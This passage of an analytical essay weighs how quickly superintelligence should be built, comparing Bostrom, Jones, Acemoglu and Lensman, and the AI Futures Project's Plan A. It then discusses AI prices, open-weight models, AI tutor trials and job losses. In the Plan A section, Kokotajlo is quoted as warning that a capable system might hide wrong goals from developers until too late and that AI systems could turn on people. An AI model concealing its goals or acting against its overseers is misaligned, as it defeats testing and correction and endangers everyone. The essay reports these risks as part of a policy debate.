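The case for hurrying also depends on the assumption that success would give people another 1,400 years to live. Bostrom considers a more modest success that gives them 60 years, instead of the 40 they would have without superintelligence. The highest risk at which building it still raises life expectancy then falls from 97% to 33%. In the simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best length of time to wait rises from eight months to almost 11 years.

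A person may also be unsure of benefiting. Superintelligence might fail to stop ageing, or the treatment might be too expensive for most people. If someone has a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life after a safe launch and otherwise keeps the usual 40 years, the threshold is 77%. With a 1% chance, it is 25%, and with no chance, any risk makes that person worse off. The claim that poor people should want an early launch therefore assumes that they would share in the results. Bostrom's paper sets aside whether they would.

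Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would make a longer wait sensible because fewer people would die in the meantime. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then must reach billions of people.

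### Consent to a shared risk

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, but Bostrom's calculation has no step where people agree to the risk. Haggstrom calls this "shockingly elitist". He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may go too far. He would instead require a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

He also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, and the 2026 opinion polls on slowing AI did not include a question about such a trade. If he is right, anyone who launched superintelligence because of Bostrom's figures would be overriding people's wishes in the belief that it was for their own good.

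Bostrom can reply that waiting also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. A dying patient might accept a 20% risk that a healthy majority would reject. Majority consent does not solve this problem, since the majority would still decide for everyone else, whether it chose to build superintelligence or to wait.

There is still a reason to treat launching differently from waiting. People who vote to wait can vote again next year, although some will have died by then, whereas nobody can vote again if a launch goes wrong. By launching, developers would also create a new danger for everyone, including people who would have been content with an ordinary lifespan.

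### Growth, learning and irreversible harm

The economist Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, studies a similar choice, asking when the economic gains from AI justify a risk of extinction. The first model in the working-paper version (Jones 2023, *The A.I. Dilemma*) assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid danger put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. In this model, society should keep using the AI as long as growth divided by the risk, here 10, is more than that multiple.

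People value their lives more as they become richer, so eventually the multiple reaches 10 and they should stop. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, that takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at a rate economists consider ordinary, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not start.

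In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single risk at launch and asks how high that risk could be before people should refuse. The parameter *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| *γ* | Highest acceptable risk for faster growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth raises the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from more wealth. Longer life makes a much bigger difference, which largely explains why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to take the risk. But he admits that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people would disagree.

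Jones leaves out the possibility that people learn something by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman, who recommended gradual adoption, include it. According to Jones's summary of their result, society may do best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if some of the costs are irreversible.

For example, suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing 30 worth of damage. Adopting it now is worth 2 on average. If people wait a year, lose 1 in benefits and learn which kind of technology it is, waiting is worth 7.2 on average. But if they could withdraw a harmful technology after it had done only 3 worth of damage, adopting it now would be worth 7.4, more than waiting.

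In that example, waiting only postpones a benefit, but in Bostrom's model people die while they wait, so both choices do irreversible harm.

### Waiting until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all advanced chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, and gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on medicine and superintelligence safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, argued in Axios' *First look* that if superintelligence arrived later, people would be better prepared and could solve more of the problems first.

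Kokotajlo disagrees with Bostrom about how much a short pause can achieve. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said a few months would probably not be enough. A capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late, so developers could not simply test it and fix what they found. They might also have to restart some training several times.

Plan A does not propose waiting indefinitely either. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that agreements between rivals tend to collapse. Its authors also expect each country to be able to hide about 1.5% of its chips, which might let it build a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade. Some critics want a delay of more than 25 years. Others think restrictions on chips would fail if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with modest hardware.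 Plan A would slow that research too, and its authors accept that a longer halt might be better than their plan.

| | Main cost of waiting | What waiting achieves | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Deaths among people now alive | Safer systems, especially just before launch | Often fast development, then a pause of months or a few years |
| Jones | Lost growth and longer lives | Avoids the risk, which does not fall with time | Accept a substantial risk only if AI also greatly reduces deaths |
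| Acemoglu and Lensman | Lost productivity | Knowledge about harms that may be irreversible | Gradual adoption |
| AI Futures Project | Postponed benefits and a growing chance that the agreement fails | Years of safety research with expert-level AI | Superintelligence in about 2040 |

Estimates of the danger matter more to the disagreement between Bostrom and the AI Futures Project than their views on future generations. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if governments adopt Plan A. If ten years of waiting reduced the risk of everyone dying from 50% to 15%, at a steady rate of about 11% a year, Bostrom's simplest timing formula would give a best wait of nine years, almost the same as under Plan A. With the same rate of progress and a starting risk of 20%, it would give 18 months.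 Bostrom does not defend any particular starting risk, and his tables cover risks from 1% to 99%.

If 0.75% of people continued to die each year, about 7% of those alive in 2030 would die by 2040. On the same figures, Plan A would still leave more survivors on average than a 2030 launch if that launch had more than a 21% chance of killing everyone. However, its authors give the plan only a 5–20% chance of happening, and a failed attempt might cause some of the harms that Bostrom expects from a badly designed pause.

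Most of the people who died during those ten years would be old or sick. Alexander hopes that expert-level AI would cure cancer by 2035, which would save many of them. But Bostrom has doubts about clinical trials, and a cure discovered in 2035 might not reach most patients until after 2040. A government that adopted Plan A could reduce the number of deaths by paying for trials and manufacturing in advance.

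## Cheap models, AI tutors and jobs

Today's AI offers some evidence on whether poor people would share in the benefits of superintelligence. Fast, competitive deployment can help worse-off people in four ways. Companies cut prices to win customers from their rivals. New companies weaken monopolies. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, so access does not depend on one company. An early release helps most where alternatives are scarce, as in a school without enough qualified teachers.

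### Two prices moving in opposite directions

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or about 47% a quarter. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

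The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% in the first quarter. Two years later, it falls half as fast. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay. A commenter on their article pointed out that finished work also requires retries and human checking, which have probably not become cheaper as quickly.

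The best models have become more expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that running the top-scoring models on three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning per question. Even if each step of reasoning costs a tenth as much, an answer that takes 100 times as many steps costs ten times as much.

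Someone who needs help with algebra can use a model with last year's abilities, so they benefit as its price falls. But a small firm may fall behind rivals that can afford the newest model, even as its own AI gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets.

### How much of the fall comes from competition?

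Prices can fall because companies accept smaller profit margins or because models cost less to run. The LessWrong post *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* explains that price cuts from competition stop once margins have shrunk to the competitive level. Technical progress can continue to lower prices after that.

Gundlach and colleagues separate the two by looking at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to one, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They attribute the fall in open-weight prices to technology, and any faster fall in other models' prices to shrinking margins. Their estimates for April 2024 to November 2025 imply the following yearly factors, which multiply together:

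| Source of the fall | Science benchmark | Mathematics benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (all models compared with open-weight ones) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, competition accounts for about 9% of the fall on the science test and 37% on the mathematics test. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. But the method counts only shrinking profit margins as competition. If a company looks for a more efficient algorithm because a rival is undercutting it, the method counts the result as technology, so competition probably matters more than these figures suggest.

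A price war in summer 2026 shows both forces at work. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that in mid-July OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut to win back customers from Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models. The table lists what happened next, with most dates taken from Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026). Developers charge per million tokens, and text the model writes costs more than text sent to it.

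| Company and model | Change in 2026 | Price per million tokens (input/output) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | Cut by 80% on July 30 | $1/$6 to $0.20/$1.20 |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Launched on August 13 at half its predecessor's price, until January 1, 2027 | $0.75/$3.75 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cut on August 21, for three months | $5/$30 to $4/$20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | Cancelled a 50% rise planned for September 1 | Stayed at $2/$10 |
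| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Launched with an output price more than 3.5 times its predecessor's | Not given |

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had helped to optimise the systems that run its models, and that its July price cuts passed on the savings, as Moyo (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*. That may explain how OpenAI could afford the cuts, but Chang's report suggests that rivals influenced its decision. The temporary discounts are better evidence of competition, because a lasting fall in costs gives a company no reason to raise its price again after three months. Anthropic said it kept Sonnet's price down to give businesses predictable costs, but raising the price would have been less risky before its rivals cut theirs.

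### Cheap now, expensive later?

Some of these prices may not last. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article noted that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that, within China, companies were using discounts to gain market share. Two months later, Moonshot was charging much more for its new model, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had announced price rises. A school or clinic that builds a service around a promotional price may have to pay more or abandon the service.

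Price cuts prompted by competition can also drive competitors out of business. Analysts cited in Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) thought OpenAI was using its size to pressure rivals that rent their computing power and do not yet earn enough to support themselves. If those rivals closed, OpenAI could raise its prices again.

New entrants have so far weakened the leader's position. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. This index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized companies to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's reached 13% within 18 months.

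Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, and attributes the change to competition. DeepSeek entered the market that month with a very cheap model, but OpenAI also released GPT-4o, which offered about the performance of GPT-4 for a sixth of the price. The timing alone doesn't show whether competition or better technology caused the change. Du's stronger evidence is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model launched in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power. Some of the gap probably also came from R1's efficient design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

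### What innovators keep

If entrants quickly copy an invention, its inventor keeps little of the value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared the extra profits that US businesses earned from innovation between 1948 and 2001 with the value of the productivity gains. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value. They captured about 7% at first, and competition then eroded their extra profits by about 20% a year. At that rate, their share would fall below 1% by the tenth year, while society would still benefit from the innovation.

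The fall in o1's price suggests that AI profits can erode even faster. But companies also keep introducing new abilities they can charge a premium for, and Du finds almost no steady downward trend in the price of flagship models. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of inventions that rivals could usually imitate. It would be a poor guide if one developer used its own AI to improve so quickly that no one could catch up, or if a few companies controlled most of the chips.

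Nordhaus divided the gains between producers and everyone else, without separating rich customers from poor ones. So even if innovators kept only 2.2%, the other 97.8% may not have reached poor people. A tool that saves a law firm a million dollars counts for as much social value as one that saves a million poor families a dollar each. Losses to workers whose skills lose value also don't show up in an average of this kind.

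### What open weights add

Open-weight models make it harder for any company to keep prices high. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that the price of access to R1 could not rise far above the cost of renting chips to run it, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. Customers who stay with closed providers can benefit too. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such releases limit what those providers can charge for a given quality, because customers could leave.

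*China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a Los Angeles entrepreneur, Li Jianian, who runs GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work. In China, where Anthropic does not offer its services, a video creator's Claude account was blocked again and he had to switch to another tool. Nobody can cut off access to a model that already runs on the user's own machine, or recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

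Open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between open and closed models widened again in 2025 after nearly closing the year before. Hardware is also expensive. A high-end consumer graphics card can cost more than a year's average income in Sierra Leone, and renting a server for a mid-sized open model costs around $15,000 a month.

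Most poor people will therefore use open models through a company that hosts them, so they depend on competition among several hosts. Xinhua reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights but restricted large cloud companies from selling access to it. Small organisations may still run the model themselves, but the restriction protects Moonshot from the hosts best placed to undercut it, so the model may not be cheap to use even though it is free to download.

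### Three trials of AI tutors

Education is a good test of whether early access helps people with few alternatives. Sierra Leone has abolished school fees, but it lacks qualified teachers, and fewer than two-thirds of its students finish junior secondary school. In 2026, researchers reported results from three randomised trials of AI tutors, including one in Sierra Leone. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' results vary.

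| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms; half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks | Test scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Tennessee | 18 middle schools; students used Khan Academy's practice software with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor; students seldom used it |
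| US university | 30 instructors; comparison between sections of the same course with and without access to a tutor | Final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower with access |

In the Sierra Leone trial, described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms in each grade at each of 12 schools to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature. The feature asks questions and gives hints instead of answers. Teachers set the goals, had students work with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, and led a discussion afterwards. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini. The average gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

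Google and Fab AI equate this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. The figure is so high partly because students in low- and middle-income countries typically progress by only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The true gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so it may be close to zero. Control classrooms carried on as usual, without Gemini or its devices and lesson format, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI itself. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so a difference in training does not explain the gain.

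Stronger students gained more. Each standard deviation of initial ability added 0.195 to the effect, so a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below only about 0.06. The tutor therefore widened the gap within each classroom, even as it narrowed the gap between these schools and schools in richer countries. Google and Fab AI want to help students who start behind, but say a more capable model won't do this without changes to teaching methods and activities. That is a reason to fix the lessons before expanding the programme, but not to withhold it from students who would otherwise get nothing.

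*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a different problem in the Tennessee trial, which is that making a tutor available does little if students don't open it. In Sierra Leone, teachers built Gemini into their lessons, and 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms used it for at least the requested 12 hours. Google and Fab AI had expected much lower use, since only about 5% of people typically take up such tools voluntarily.

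*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) reports that access to a tutor lowered students' results at the US university by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students who get help too easily may practise less, but lower grades alone can't show whether that happened here.

The trials covered students of different ages and used different measures, so it would be wrong to average their results. They do show that a school cannot assume an AI tutor will help just because another one helped elsewhere. If a tutor were equally likely to raise results by 0.26 or lower them by 0.37, giving it to every school at once would lower results by 0.055 on average. Testing it in a few schools and expanding only if it works would eventually raise results by 0.13 on average, because the other schools would avoid the tutor if it lowered results.

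Testing an AI tutor before schools adopt it need not take long. The Sierra Leone trial ended in December 2025, and Google announced the results in June 2026 in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). Google had launched Guided Learning in August 2025, so schools could use it for ten months before they could read this evidence. A government with too few devices for every school could distribute the first ones by lottery, then compare schools with and without them, without delaying anyone. But an eight-week trial cannot show what happens to students who rely on a tutor for years.

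### Who is using AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's September 2025 economic index found that countries with 1% higher income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per working-age person. If that pattern held, a country ten times as rich per person would use it about five times as much per working-age person.

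Both sets of figures have weaknesses. Microsoft bases its estimates of AI use partly on its own data, and Anthropic counts only its own product, which is not sold everywhere. Microsoft also found that people in Africa used DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, two to four times as much as people in other regions. This suggests that price and availability matter, which fits the case for open models.

But the price of the model may no longer be the main obstacle. Students in the Sierra Leone trial exchanged about 130 messages each with Gemini. If each message used 2,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation that the model has to process again, the total would be about 30 cents per student even if every token were charged at Luna's output price. Another 13-fold fall in AI prices would therefore save each student less than 30 cents. The device, electricity, internet connection and teacher training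 would cost far more. Cheaper models also wouldn't give people internet access, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated that only 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Cheap AI can also take over the jobs of people who buy it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records covering millions of US workers. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work.

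Another possible explanation for the timing is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's jobs equally, but not of one that mainly hits junior programmers. A firm short of money might stop hiring trainees first, even without AI.

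Studies of the whole labour market have found smaller effects. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025), from Yale's Budget Lab, found that the mix of US occupations had changed only slightly faster than in earlier periods of technological change, and that the shift began before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in Denmark to official records, and found no average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

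These results do not necessarily conflict, because young people entering a few occupations are too small a group to change a national average. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published by Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, though this drop was barely statistically significant. The evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed jobs is therefore moderate, and the evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker. Most of these data also predate the stronger models of 2026, so they provide little evidence about the effect of systems that can complete a day's work alone.

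### Why the speed of job losses matters

The harm done by losing a given number of jobs can vary greatly depending on how quickly they disappear. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people. Each year 3,000 of them retire or change careers, and employers normally hire 3,000 newcomers to replace them. AI then eliminates 30,000 of the jobs.

| | Over ten years | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost through ordinary departures | 30,000 | 9,000 |
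| Workers dismissed | 0 | 21,000 |
| Newcomers who find no opening | 30,000 | 9,000 |

In the slow case, employers can stop hiring, as they may already be doing in some jobs exposed to AI. Only people hoping to enter these jobs are harmed, and most can train for something else if they have enough warning. In the fast case, thousands of experienced workers lose their jobs, and a student who started a four-year degree before the change began will graduate after it has finished.

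Laid-off workers also lose more when unemployment is high. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, but 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Those losses came in recessions, and a boom driven by AI might create other jobs more quickly. But if fast automation pushed unemployment up that far, it could double each worker's loss and increase the number of layoffs.

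A benefit assessment that only adds up money can miss how unevenly gains and losses are spread. If each of the 21,000 dismissed workers had earned $50,000 a year and lost 1.4 years of earnings, they would lose about $1.5 billion in total. A tool that saved ten million customers $150 each would offset that loss, so the net effect would be about zero even though each worker had lost $70,000.

### When speed helps worse-off people

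Fast deployment is most likely to help when people have no good alternative, can actually use the product, and can stop using it if it fails. The Sierra Leone classrooms came close to meeting these conditions because someone had supplied the devices and trained the teachers. Some technologies also help people who never buy them. For example, driverless cars help pedestrians if they hit fewer of them than human drivers do. Competition strengthens the case for fast deployment if enough companies survive to keep prices low.

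A fast rollout is more likely to leave some groups worse off when the new system replaces something that already worked, or when its harms fall on people who get little of the benefit. The university students may have had adequate teaching before they got an AI tutor. Workers in an exposed occupation may lose more in wages than they save as customers, and people living beside a data centre may breathe its exhaust while others get cheaper answers. A slower rollout helps these people only if someone uses the time to retrain workers, improve lessons or install pollution controls.

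Cheap access also depends less on the speed of frontier development than companies sometimes imply. Prices for existing abilities fall as engineers improve efficiency, rivals compete and open models catch up. Most of this could continue if governments limited how fast the most capable models advanced, though some of it would slow because new models help cut the cost of running old ones, as GPT-5.6 did for OpenAI. But a student in Port Loko, the district where the Sierra Leone trial took place, would probably benefit more from a tablet and a trained teacher than from next year's best model.
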